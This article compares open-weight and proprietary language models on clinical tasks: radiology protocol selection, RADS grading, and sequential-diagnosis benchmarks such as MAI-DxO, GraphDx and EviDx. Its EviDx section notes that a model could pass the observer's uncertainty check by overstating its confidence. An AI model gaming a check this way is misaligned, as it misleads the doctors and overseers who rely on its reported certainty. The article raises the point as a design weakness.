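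The way judgements were counted probably matters too in this study. A score of 87.9% is impossible with 100 forms, and its confidence interval fits about 200 judgements, so the free-text contrast scores seem to be based on roughly two judgements per form. A form with one of its two judgements wrong would lose half a point on contrast but fail "all correct". This would explain why no free-text row has a measured figure above its product, and why medgemma's is 6 points below. Four of the five fixed-format rows have measured figures slightly above their products.

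Errors also accumulate when a procedure makes the model decide in steps. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b with constrained decoding to sort a Munich hospital's old reports into 150 templates. The model chose the modality, then the type of examination, then the template. The system produced structured output for 96.5% of 2.19 million reports, but in a test sample of 914 reports it picked the best template for only 74.4%.

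Of the 766 test reports that covered a single body region, 36 first went wrong at the modality, 31 at the examination type and 63 at the template. The success rates at the three steps were 95.3%, 95.8% and 91.0%. Each rate counts only the reports that were still right at that point, so their product is the overall success rate, 83.0%. When the researchers supplied the correct modality, only 19 more reports ended up with the best template, so about half of the 36 reports with a corrected modality probably went wrong at a later step.

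### What the format did to the gap

Bahaaeldin and colleagues conclude that the fixed format narrowed the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. The gap in fully correct protocols between the best model of each kind fell from 35 points to 25, but only because the best proprietary score fell from 76% to 66%. The best open-weight score was 41% with and without the fixed format. Measured against GPT-5-Thinking in free text, the share of the gap that the format closed was 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b, −0.03 for Qwen and 0.07 for medgemma, all effectively zero.

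The totals were stable, but with the format gpt-oss-120b gained 10 points on urgency and lost 14 on contrast. Some of the loss on contrast may come from the marking, since a radiologist reading free text can accept a loosely worded answer.

The proprietary models' scores changed much more. Gemini rose from 53% to 66%, although the confidence intervals overlap, and GPT-5-Thinking fell from 76% to 53%. The researchers used the proprietary models through their web pages, where the format was only an instruction, so blocked tokens can't explain that fall. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) also found that the instruction was the main source of harm. It tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it when the prompt only asked for the format.

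The two studies differ, however, on which models lose accuracy. Lee and colleagues found losses mainly in open-weight models and almost none in three recent proprietary ones, whereas the open-weight models in the Bonn study lost almost no accuracy. A hospital therefore can't predict the effect from the type of model and has to test its own model with its own form. Both studies suggest letting the model answer freely and converting the answer in a second step, which recovered most of the lost accuracy in Lee's tests.

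Very small models may be at greater risk. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry had a valid format with or without constrained decoding, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A calendar would accept that entry, just as a scheduling system would accept a valid protocol with the wrong urgency.

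Nguyen and colleagues argue that such losses usually come from comparisons that change the prompt as well as the decoding. In their own tests on mathematics and letter puzzles, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and expected output format stayed the same. That explanation doesn't obviously apply to Ray's calendar test, which required the same record in both versions, but the test is only one result from one small model.

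### Assigning categories to radiology reports

The Bonn study did not report how often the free answers were unusable, so its results don't separate errors of format from errors of judgement. *Multi-RADS Synthetic Radiology Report Dataset and Head-to-Head Benchmarking* (Bose, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. The task was to read a report and give its category in one of the RADS schemes, which radiologists use to grade findings by risk (BI-RADS for the breast, for example). The researchers tested 41 configurations of small open-weight models and GPT-5.2 on 1,600 synthetic reports. The prompt contained the scheme's rules and an instruction to output only the category, but the researchers did not use constrained decoding.

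GPT-5.2 gave a valid category 99.8% of the time and the correct one 81.1% of the time. The open-weight models together gave a valid category 96.8% of the time and the correct one 61.1% of the time. Of their valid answers, 63.1% were correct. If their invalid answers had all been valid and correct at that same rate, their accuracy would have risen by 2 points, closing a tenth of the 20-point gap with GPT-5.2.

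Grouping the schemes by complexity makes this clearer.

| Complexity of the scheme | Open-weight: valid | Open-weight: correct | GPT-5.2: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93.9% | 73.5% | 91.0% |
| Moderate | 97.0% | 62.1% | 76.9% |
| High | 98.0% | 49.4% | 90.0% |

On the most complex schemes, which cover liver and prostate scans, the open-weight models almost always used the required format, but their answers were wrong half the time.

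These averages include some very small models that no hospital would choose. The gpt-oss-20b model scored 78.0%, only 3 percentage points below GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also had an advantage because it was one of the models that wrote the synthetic reports and because the open-weight models ran in compressed form.

Bose and colleagues also tested three models, including GPT-5.2, on five complex schemes with and without the rules and output instruction. Including them raised validity from 96.7% to 99.2% and accuracy from 69.6% to 78.5%. Better validity alone would have added less than 2 of those 9 points. The rest came from more accurate valid answers, most likely because the prompt included the rules. Running the rules as program code can improve accuracy further. In *Improving O-RADS Risk Stratification from Ultrasound Reports* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy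 on ovarian ultrasound from 78.5% to 98.2%.

There is no single rulebook of this kind for choosing a protocol, because much of the choice is local habit, but a hospital's past decisions can serve as a guide instead. In *Automated Chest CT Protocol Selection via Large Language Model Derived Text Embeddings*, Hosseini, Pouromidi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B inside a Toronto hospital's network, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of 228,099 past requests to choose one of 18 chest CT protocols. The classifier can only output one of those 18 labels, so its answer is always a valid option, as with a fixed output format.

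On 300 cases, the system agreed with a panel of four radiologists 80% of the time, compared with 83% for the protocols assigned in routine practice. The difference was not significant. The system did worst on a rare protocol that combines a search for lung clots with a standard contrast scan. It chose this protocol in 4 of 12 cases, while routine practice chose it in 9.

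## A simulated panel of doctors that orders tests

A doctor who meets a new patient must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when the evidence is good enough to name a disease. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) plans these steps by having one language model play a panel of five doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 with MAI-DxO solved about 80% of a set of very difficult cases, while experienced physicians solved 20%. It also reported that MAI-DxO improved open-weight models, which matters more to a hospital that can't use o3.

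### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

The researchers turned 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into interactive exercises. The cases come from the same Massachusetts General Hospital series that Buckley and colleagues used. The team kept the latest 56 hidden until the planner's design was final. Buckley's models read a complete record, but here the model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. On each turn it can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

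A second language model, the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini), has the full case file, including the diagnosis. It supplies only the findings that the model being tested requests, refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. If the model orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result without marking it as invented. An earlier version replied "Not Available", which hinted at which tests the real doctors had not ordered and discouraged reasonable alternatives. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic, but agreed after discussion that none gave the diagnosis away.

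A judge, o3, then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 5 means the same disease as the published one or a more specific version of it, and a 4 means the right disease with a minor detail missing. A 3 means the right general category with a major error, such as the wrong cause. Only scores of 4 and 5 count as correct, because they would lead to largely the same treatment for the patient. Physicians independently graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge about whether five were correct. They thought the judge had been too strict on four of those five.

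The benchmark also tracks the total cost. A language model matches each test order to a billing code, and the price comes from a large US health system's 2023 list. Each visit costs $300, however many questions the model being tested asks, and ends when that model orders a test. Cost is partly a stand-in for other burdens on the patient, such as invasive procedures and waiting.

### One round of the panel

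Each member of the panel has one job. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities and updates it after every new finding. Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish between these diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would add little information. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

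After this debate, the panel takes one of the three actions the benchmark allows. It gives a diagnosis only if its certainty exceeds a threshold. In the version with a budget, a separate model call estimates the price of each proposed test and the running total, and the panel can cancel tests before ordering them.

Nori and colleagues print the full exchange for a case that the journal published on 26 June 2025. They ran it the same day, so the model can't have seen the answer in training. The opening text described a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue in her abdomen and chest and around her heart and blood vessels. The panel asked 15 questions over three turns and learned that the breathlessness had worsened over two months, that she was very thirsty, and that earlier scans had shown thickening around the kidneys and aorta.

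The panel then ranked IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder that makes tissue thicken and scar) first, Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare disease in which certain immune cells build up in organs and bones) second and lymphoma third. Dr. Challenger pointed out that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, but accepted that an IgG4 blood test was quicker and cheaper. The panel ordered that test and two other inexpensive blood tests, and Dr. Stewardship approved.

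The IgG4 level was normal, so the panel now considered Erdheim-Chester disease the most likely diagnosis. It ordered a biopsy of the tissue around a kidney, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a BRAF mutation. All three results fitted the disease, and the panel diagnosed it. The panel then received a standard message asking whether it was sure and whether a further test might help. It repeated its diagnosis, which was correct, and the case ended.

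### What the planner added to o3

| System | Correct (%) | Cost of tests and visits per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| o3 with the planner, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| o3 with the planner and a budget | 79.9 | $2,397 |
| o3 with several panels | 85.5 | $7,184 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| Physicians (latest 56 cases only) | 19.9 | $2,963 |

With no budget limit, the planner cut o3's costs by 40% and raised its accuracy by 3.3 points, though the accuracy gain was not statistically significant. o3 alone already had nearly all of the fourfold lead over physicians in accuracy. The 56 cases given to the physicians were not unusually hard for the system, since o3 with the planner scored 83.9% on them.

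The significant gain in accuracy came from running several panels independently and having one more panel choose the best diagnosis. The cost includes every test that any panel ordered, counting duplicates once. A hospital using this method would have to perform all those tests on one patient or run the panels on results it already had.

The savings seem to come mostly from asking questions before ordering tests. One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered $3,431 of tests, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first, confirmed the answer with a blood test and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it is weak evidence of how often a single question makes expensive tests unnecessary.

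### The planner with open-weight models

Nori and colleagues also tried the planner on other models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Accuracy rose by 11 points on average, and weaker models tended to gain more. The gain was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini.

The paper plots each model's accuracy but doesn't state the two open-weight results in its text, so the share of the gap closed can only be illustrated with an assumed score. Suppose an open-weight model solves 50% of the cases alone and gains the average 11 points with the planner. It would close 38% of the gap to o3 alone and 34% of the gap to o3 with the planner. If both models used the planner, the gap between them would shrink from 28.6 points to 20.9. The open-weight model would need to gain almost 29 points to match o3 alone.

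A later paper, *GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found much less benefit from the planner when it was run on three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3). The test used 200 cases based on medical exam questions and 200 from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from a Boston hospital. One language model simulated the patients, and another scored each diagnosis from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a success. The last column gives the results for the paper's own planner, also called GraphDx.

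| Cases | Model | Success alone (%) | Success with MAI-DxO (%) | Harmful alone (%) | Harmful with MAI-DxO (%) | Success with GraphDx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 88.7 |
| Exam | Kimi K2 | 66.8 | 64.0 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 93.2 |
| Exam | Llama 3.3 | 65.7 | 50.3 | 12.5 | 42.3 | 88.3 |
| Hospital | DeepSeek-V3 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 83.0 |
| Hospital | Kimi K2 | 54.2 | 45.0 | 23.2 | 36.5 | 79.3 |
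| Hospital | Llama 3.3 | 50.3 | 30.8 | 22.0 | 57.2 | 82.2 |

MAI-DxO helped in one of the six settings. In the other five it lowered the success rate and raised the rate of harmful results, so it would widen the gap with any stronger model. Testing costs rose by at least half in five of the six settings, whereas they fell with o3. Llama 3.3 took about 17 turns per case with MAI-DxO and about four without it.

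Tan and colleagues attribute the failures to the planner's complicated prompts, which weaker models have trouble following. The two results may both be right, because Nori and colleagues limited their claim to "sufficiently capable" models, and DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, while DeepSeek-V3 does not. But the rerun comes from a team with a competing method, and that team may have worked from a reconstruction, since Microsoft did not release MAI-DxO when it announced it.

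GraphDx replaces most of the debate with ordinary code. A language model first builds a graph that links each disease to its typical findings, and each finding to the tests that could detect it. During a case, the code adds to a disease's score for each typical finding that is present and subtracts for each one that is absent. It then ranks the possible tests:

usefulness of a test = value of the findings it could check ÷ (1 + cost × invasiveness)

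The code scores a finding higher if it distinguishes between the leading diagnoses. The model receives these rankings as advice and still chooses the next step. Llama 3.3 solved 65.7% of the exam cases alone, 77.5% when it could consult the graph, and 88.3% when the code also did the scoring and ranking.

These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, since the graph seems to have covered the diseases in the test cases. On separate hospital cases whose diseases Tan and colleagues had left out of the graph, DeepSeek-V3's average score rose by 1.0 points instead of 1.7. The study included no proprietary models, so it can't show how much of the gap with them GraphDx closed.

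A hospital can also train a model to gather evidence instead of prompting it to. On 100 hard cases in *MedAction* (2026), the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B diagnosed 46% correctly before retraining and 70% after. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small proprietary model from early 2025, scored 62%. The retrained model's tests cost $1,011 per case, compared with $841 for the original and $1,162 for o3-mini. The original model stopped after about three turns, one fewer than the others, which lowered its test costs but also its accuracy.

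### The comparison with physicians

The 21 physicians were generalists from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years of experience. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* objected that the physicians had to work without search engines, colleagues, textbooks or AI, and that the test was about rare diseases. A generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist.

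Nori and colleagues banned searching because the physicians could have found the published cases and their answers online. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), described the restrictions as a way to compare the system fairly with "raw human performance". The ban on searching for the cases is justified, but the physicians' scores, the best of which was 41%, don't measure what doctors achieve with their usual resources.

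The choice of cases is a bigger problem for decision support. Every patient in the benchmark has a disease notable enough to publish, and none is healthy or has a harmless complaint. The benchmark therefore can't be used to measure how often the planner would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one, and a planner built to look for overlooked diseases could well make that mistake. King and Nori accept that the system needs testing on everyday cases.

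Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object to pitting AI against doctors and argue that the aim should be to make good doctors better. Testing this would require an experiment in which doctors work with and without the planner, but Microsoft's study tested doctors and the planner separately.

### Invented results and hindsight

In the case of the 63-year-old woman, the gatekeeper made up 12 of its 21 replies, including the normal IgG4 level, the leg X-rays and the biopsy. The panel had written in advance that certain cells in the biopsy would prove Erdheim-Chester disease, and the gatekeeper, which had the diagnosis in its file, reported those cells. The mutation result was real, so the diagnosis did not depend on invented evidence alone.

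In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) tested whether such invented results give away the diagnosis. They had several open-weight models invent laboratory results for real emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, then trained a program on real results to predict the diagnosis. Telling the inventing model the diagnosis raised the program's accuracy on the invented results by at most 1.4 points. Results invented by gatekeepers of Microsoft's type kept only 16% to 62% of the diagnostic signal in the real ones.

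In 175 cases where laboratory tests usually settle the diagnosis, however, a 32-billion-parameter model put the right disease among its top five 8.0 percentage points more often with invented results than with real ones. The gatekeeper had often replaced a patient's unexpectedly normal result with the abnormal one that textbooks predict. Zhu and colleagues' analysis was exploratory, and they didn't test o4-mini or include biopsies and scans, whose written reports give a gatekeeper more room to hint at the diagnosis.

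They found a larger effect in the opening descriptions. Four open-weight models diagnosed 25.4% of cases correctly from information recorded on arrival and 39.7% from a benchmark-style summary written later. Part of that difference is legitimate, because a doctor could have learned some of the extra information by talking to the patient. In Microsoft's example, though, the three-sentence opening already mentioned thickened tissue around the heart and vessels, which the real doctors learned from scans.

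Six models that ordered their own tests also scored an average of 7.2 points higher with the later summaries, but their ranking barely changed. Such hindsight would inflate the 80% figure more than it would distort the comparison between o3 with and without the planner.

### What the bill leaves out

The cost measure also has gaps. The panel learned the woman's CT and MRI findings by asking about earlier scans, and its 15 questions cost $300 in total. Ordering the same scans would have added their price to the total. Some of the planner's savings may come from this pricing rule, although a sensible doctor would also ask about earlier scans.

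Computing costs are small compared with the price of tests. Running the panel on o3 cost about $0.15 per case. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the computing cost of a small self-hosted model with a five-stage workflow at $0.0072 per case, compared with $0.0110 and $0.0128 for two cloud models. At these rates, a hospital with 10,000 cases a year would save at most $56 a year by self-hosting.

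Low spending on tests can also hide unsafe care. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, without a planner, on the records of 400 emergency patients with chest pain. The models ordered tests at US Medicare prices and received only results that were in the record. If a test had never been done, the model was told so and still charged for it. This avoids invented findings but brings back the hint that Microsoft wanted to remove, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

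Qwen3.8-27B was the most accurate model and the cheapest, with a median cost of $105 per patient. It was correct for about half of the patients but missed 30.2% of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment, such as heart attacks and blood clots in the lung. Qwen3.6-35B cost $374 and was slightly less accurate overall, but it missed 24.5% of these diagnoses. A hospital that chose between the two by accuracy and cost, the measures Microsoft's benchmark reports, would pick the model that misses more emergencies.

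Four Chinese emergency physicians also worked through these cases. On 307 of them, they scored lower than Qwen3.8-27B, spent $613 per patient and missed 33.6% of the urgent diagnoses. Individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. The physicians read machine translations and used an unfamiliar system, so this comparison has the same weakness as Microsoft's.

Wu and colleagues also gave each model the complete record at once, including every test result. In 45% of the cases that a model had failed when ordering its own tests, it failed again with the complete record, so a planner that only improved the choice of tests could fix at most the other 55%. Some of those may not need a panel of doctors, because several models kept ordering a test after being told it was unavailable, and a few lines of code could block the repeat orders.

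## Small open-weight models that must gather the evidence themselves

MAI-DxO, the simulated panel of doctors, made three open-weight models worse in most of the GraphDx tests, apparently because its prompts were too complicated for them. Those models were far larger than a clinic could run on one graphics card. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applies a different procedure to models with as few as 8 billion parameters, which have to work through a patient's record piece by piece. Two years earlier, researchers in Munich had shown how badly open-weight models could do at this.

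### Llama 2 on real hospital records

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested five versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the records of 2,400 patients with acute abdominal pain from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The study includes no proprietary models because the database's terms prohibited sending records to online services.

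Four hospital doctors and the models were tested on 80 of these patients, all with the full record. The doctors averaged about 89% accuracy, and the models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower. In another test, on all 2,400 patients, the three general-purpose models had to request the physical examination, laboratory tests and scans themselves. Their accuracy was between 45.5% and 54.9%, which was 11 to 13 points lower than when they were given the full record.

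The models also failed at tasks that need no medical judgement. Given a laboratory value and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low results as low. The models requested a nonexistent tool once every two to five patients. Presenting the same findings in a different order changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points.

These results are now out of date. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, including Hager, 2026) introduces a larger test from the same database, with 10,000 admissions and 19 diseases. The model has to name the exact item it wants, such as a troponin test or an examination of the abdomen. Size still matters a great deal. The larger models reached 82% to 88%, and Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters reached 51.3%. Scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the new one includes only admissions whose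 records contain enough evidence for a diagnosis.

### What having to ask costs

Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how much diagnostic accuracy 15 models lose when they must request the evidence themselves. They used 468 cases drawn from medical exams, hospital records and published case reports, and each model diagnosed every case twice. The first time, it read the full record. The second time, it saw only the patient's basic details and main complaint, and had up to ten turns to request the history, the physical examination or a named test, one per turn. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct diagnoses for nine of the models.

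| Model | Type | Full record | Must ask | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 65.2 | 49.4 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | proprietary | 45.5 | 36.5 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open-weight | 59.2 | 46.2 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | open-weight | 59.4 | 48.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | open-weight | 57.7 | 45.1 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | open-weight | 53.4 | 39.5 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | open-weight | 36.8 | 24.8 | 12.0 |
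| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | open-weight | 53.4 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | open-weight | 47.0 | 23.3 | 23.7 |

All 15 models lost accuracy, by 12.75 points on average. The two proprietary models lost 12.4 points and the 13 open-weight models 12.8 (counting DeepSeek-V3 as open-weight, although the paper groups it with the proprietary models). These figures don't really support the paper's description of the loss as more pronounced in open-weight models. Gemini's lead over Qwen3-32B shrank from 27 cases to 5, only because Gemini lost more.

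The two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models in the table lost the most. These are smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Zhan and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a model to reason about facts it already has but doesn't help it decide what to ask next. When models went wrong without the full record, they often moved straight from an exactly correct diagnosis to a wrong one, with no sign of becoming more cautious.

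Some of the loss may come from the simulated patient. If the record doesn't mention a symptom, the simulator can answer that the patient denies it, which turns missing information into a negative finding. DeepSeek-V3 prepared the cases and graded the answers, and was also one of the models tested.

*Hx2Dx*, the conversational test on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, also found that every model did worse when it had to conduct the conversation. It used a different simulator, which returns only documented results and reports any other test as unavailable. Weaker models closed much of their gap with the strongest ones when the right questions were asked, so a procedure that improves the questions ought to help weaker models most. *MeDxAgent* (2026) provides some support for this. Its four cooperating agents recovered 52.3% of the accuracy lost when models had to ask for information instead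 of receiving all of it.

### How EviDx works

EviDx first builds the patient environment. A language model sorts the text of a published case into a record with separate entries for the history, symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and scans. A second pass compares this record with the original text and adds whatever is missing, including negative findings such as "no fever". The model being tested starts with a short summary instead of the whole record, and can call up a menu of the available data.

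The second part, the scaffold, gives the model being tested the role of diagnostician. At every step the model lists the possible diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1, gives its reason for the next step and calls one tool. If it requests patient data, ordinary program code fetches the entry. If it submits a medical question, a consultant, also played by a language model, breaks the question into search phrases, searches medical textbooks and the reference work StatPearls, and writes a reply. The model therefore doesn't have to recall every diagnostic criterion, but it does have to choose what to look up.

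The third part, the observer, is a rule that runs when the model tries to finish. It calculates two numbers:

uncertainty = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

coverage = sections of the record that the model has opened ÷ sections available

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to diagnosis i. Uncertainty is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one disease and 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two. A list with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% has an uncertainty of 1.37, and one with 80%, 10% and 10% has 0.92. At a limit of 1.15, the observer would reject the first list and, if coverage was also high enough, accept the second.

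If either number is outside its limit, the observer sends the model back to gather more evidence but doesn't tell it what to look for. The limits loosen over time so that the model doesn't get stuck. The permitted uncertainty rises by 0.05 per step after the fifth step, and the required coverage falls by 0.01 per step after the tenth, though never below 0.1. The run ends after 50 steps even if the limits haven't been met.

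In one of the paper's examples, a patient had anaemia and hidden bleeding from the gut. An endoscopy had found a pouch with an ulcer beside it in the lower small intestine. This suggests Meckel's diverticulum, a pouch some people are born with, but the scan for it was negative. Without the observer, Ministral3-8B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral, gave the wrong diagnosis because of the negative scan. With the observer, its first attempt to finish failed when its uncertainty was 1.16, above the limit of 1.15, and it had read only 35% of the record. After the model checked the patient's other symptoms, its uncertainty fell to 0.88 and the observer accepted the correct diagnosis.

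By the time the observer stepped in, the model had read about the pouch, and the consultant had linked such pouches to Meckel's diverticulum. The extra checks may have helped mainly by making the model reconsider.

The observer's weakness is that it relies on probabilities reported by the model itself. The instructions also tell the model that the observer will block it if its probabilities are too evenly spread. A model could pass the uncertainty check by reporting more confidence than the evidence justifies, whether or not its answer is right. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that confidence doesn't guarantee sufficient evidence, so they added the coverage check. But that check counts the sections the model has opened, whether or not they matter for the diagnosis.

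EviDx also makes gathering evidence easier than it would be with a new patient, because the menu shows what data exist and a request for laboratory results without a test name returns all of them. It tests whether a model can search a record that doctors have already filled in, which is useful in a hospital but is a different skill from deciding which tests to order.

### Large gains when the model can choose from options

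The researchers tested four large models and three small ones on 100 cases from each of three collections: clinical cases from the *JAMA* journals, diagnostic questions from the expert-level exam set MedXpertQA, and journal cases from DiagnosisArena. The baseline was the same model working as a single agent. It seems to have received the whole case at once, since its recall of the key evidence was almost always 100%. For each case, the models first wrote a diagnosis in their own words and then answered a multiple-choice question.

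The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the single agent, followed by the percentage with the full EviDx system.

| Model | Type | *JAMA*, multiple choice | *JAMA*, open-ended | DiagnosisArena, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | proprietary | 53 → 66 | 42 → 50 | 37 → 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | proprietary | 54 → 63 | 41 → 44 | 36 → 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight | 52 → 58 | 39 → 43 | 24 → 26 |
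| GLM-5 | open-weight | 45 → 57 | 22 → 25 | 26 → 34 |
| Ministral3-8B | open-weight | 19 → 46 | 21 → 24 | 8 → 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | open-weight | 18 → 44 | 8 → 10 | 1 → 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open-weight | 17 → 31 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 0 |

On the *JAMA* multiple-choice questions, the small models gained 14 to 27 points. Nearly all of the gain for Ministral and Llama came from the scaffold, since removing the observer lowered their scores by only 1 or 2 points. The observer accounted for 14 points of Qwen's 26-point gain. It blocked 492 of Qwen's attempts to finish, nearly five per case.

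These gains are less impressive than they look, partly because all three small models scored below chance on their own. The *JAMA* questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The low scores suggest that some of the wrong answers were unusable, or that the models were drawn to tempting wrong options. Part of the gain may therefore come from getting the model to give a usable answer.

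The second is that the large gains appeared only on *JAMA*. On the other two collections the small models gained 3 to 9 points on multiple choice, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. With 100 cases per collection, the study was too small to reliably tell whether gains of that size are real.

Small models also had trouble using the tools. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made no formatting errors when calling them, while Llama-3.1-8B failed more than 500 times, often by writing ordinary text instead of a tool call. Constrained decoding, which the Bonn researchers used for radiology protocols, could prevent many of these failures.

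### What the options hide

The open-ended results are much worse than the multiple-choice ones. With EviDx, Qwen3-8B picked the right option in 44 of the 100 *JAMA* cases but named the right answer without options in only 10. So in at least 34 cases it picked the right answer from a list but didn't produce it unaided. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in at least 16 cases. On DiagnosisArena, Llama-3.1-8B didn't name a single correct diagnosis with EviDx.

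Answer options hide missing knowledge because they name the disease, so the model only has to find it more plausible than the alternatives. A model that has never learned to connect a set of findings with a rare disease may still know enough to rule out two of four options, and guessing between the remaining two would be right half the time. EviDx's scaffold suits this kind of elimination because the model can look up the features that distinguish one disease from another. It helps much less when the model doesn't think of the right disease.

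With EviDx, Qwen3-8B closed 74% of its gap with single-agent Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the *JAMA* multiple-choice questions, but 6% on the open-ended ones. When Claude also uses EviDx, the multiple-choice gap shrinks from 35 points to 22, but the open-ended gap grows from 34 to 40.

In one case that Llama got wrong, the observer blocked the model's first attempt to finish and made it fetch the family history. Llama then had the necessary clues but still couldn't distinguish familial hypercholesterolaemia from dysbetalipoproteinaemia, two inherited disorders of blood fats. Zeng and colleagues conclude that controlling the process can't replace medical knowledge that the model lacks.

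The open-ended score is usually the relevant one for a hospital, because doctors aren't given four diagnoses to choose from. A model that chooses well could still help a doctor who has already written a short list, but only if the right disease is on it. The model would be least useful when the doctor has overlooked the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion matters most.

### Better answers from less of the evidence

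EviDx also checks whether a model found the important evidence and whether it used that evidence in its final reasoning. To create the reference list of evidence, GPT-5.2 was given the correct diagnosis for each case and picked out the decisive passages. Three physicians reviewed 515 of these passages and judged 98.4% of them relevant and useful by majority.

On the *JAMA* cases, Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 17% to 31% with EviDx, while the share of key evidence it used in its reasoning fell from 63.8% to 15.1%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 26 points, and its use of evidence fell from 45.1% to 37.0%. Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the fall to how they measured evidence use. A single agent given the whole case tends to copy passages into its reasoning, which counts as using them, while a model that works with tools tends to paraphrase and compress.

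That can't be the whole explanation, because the small models also retrieved less. Llama found only 62.6% of the key evidence with EviDx and Qwen 76.9%, compared with 96.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The small models still chose the right option more often than before. This is quite possible with four options, since a single finding may rule out three of them.

Zhan and colleagues saw a related problem in models with no such procedure. They asked each model for three pieces of evidence to support its diagnosis and checked them against what the model had learned in the conversation. When models had to ask for their findings, the quality of this evidence fell by 24.36 points, almost twice as much as accuracy did. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an exactly correct diagnosis in 49.4% of cases but fully supported evidence in only 42.5%, so in at least 6.9% of cases its diagnosis was right but its evidence was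 not fully supported. A doctor can't check such an answer against the record or easily distinguish it from a lucky guess.

### Frontier models gain from procedures too

EviDx also improved the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 13 points on the *JAMA* multiple-choice questions and 8 on the open-ended ones, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 6 and 4. DeepSeek was almost level with Claude without EviDx, but 8 points behind with it on multiple choice and 7 behind on open-ended diagnosis. The sample of 100 cases is too small to be sure that the gap widened.

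In *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) show larger effects on frontier models. They used 2,563 respiratory guidelines and reference documents to build a profile of each lung disease. Each profile lists the disease's typical findings, findings that count against it, diseases that resemble it, required tests and the conditions for settling on the diagnosis. When the model proposes a disease, VeriDx compares the evidence with the profile and marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated. Missing information counts as unresolved, never as a negative finding.

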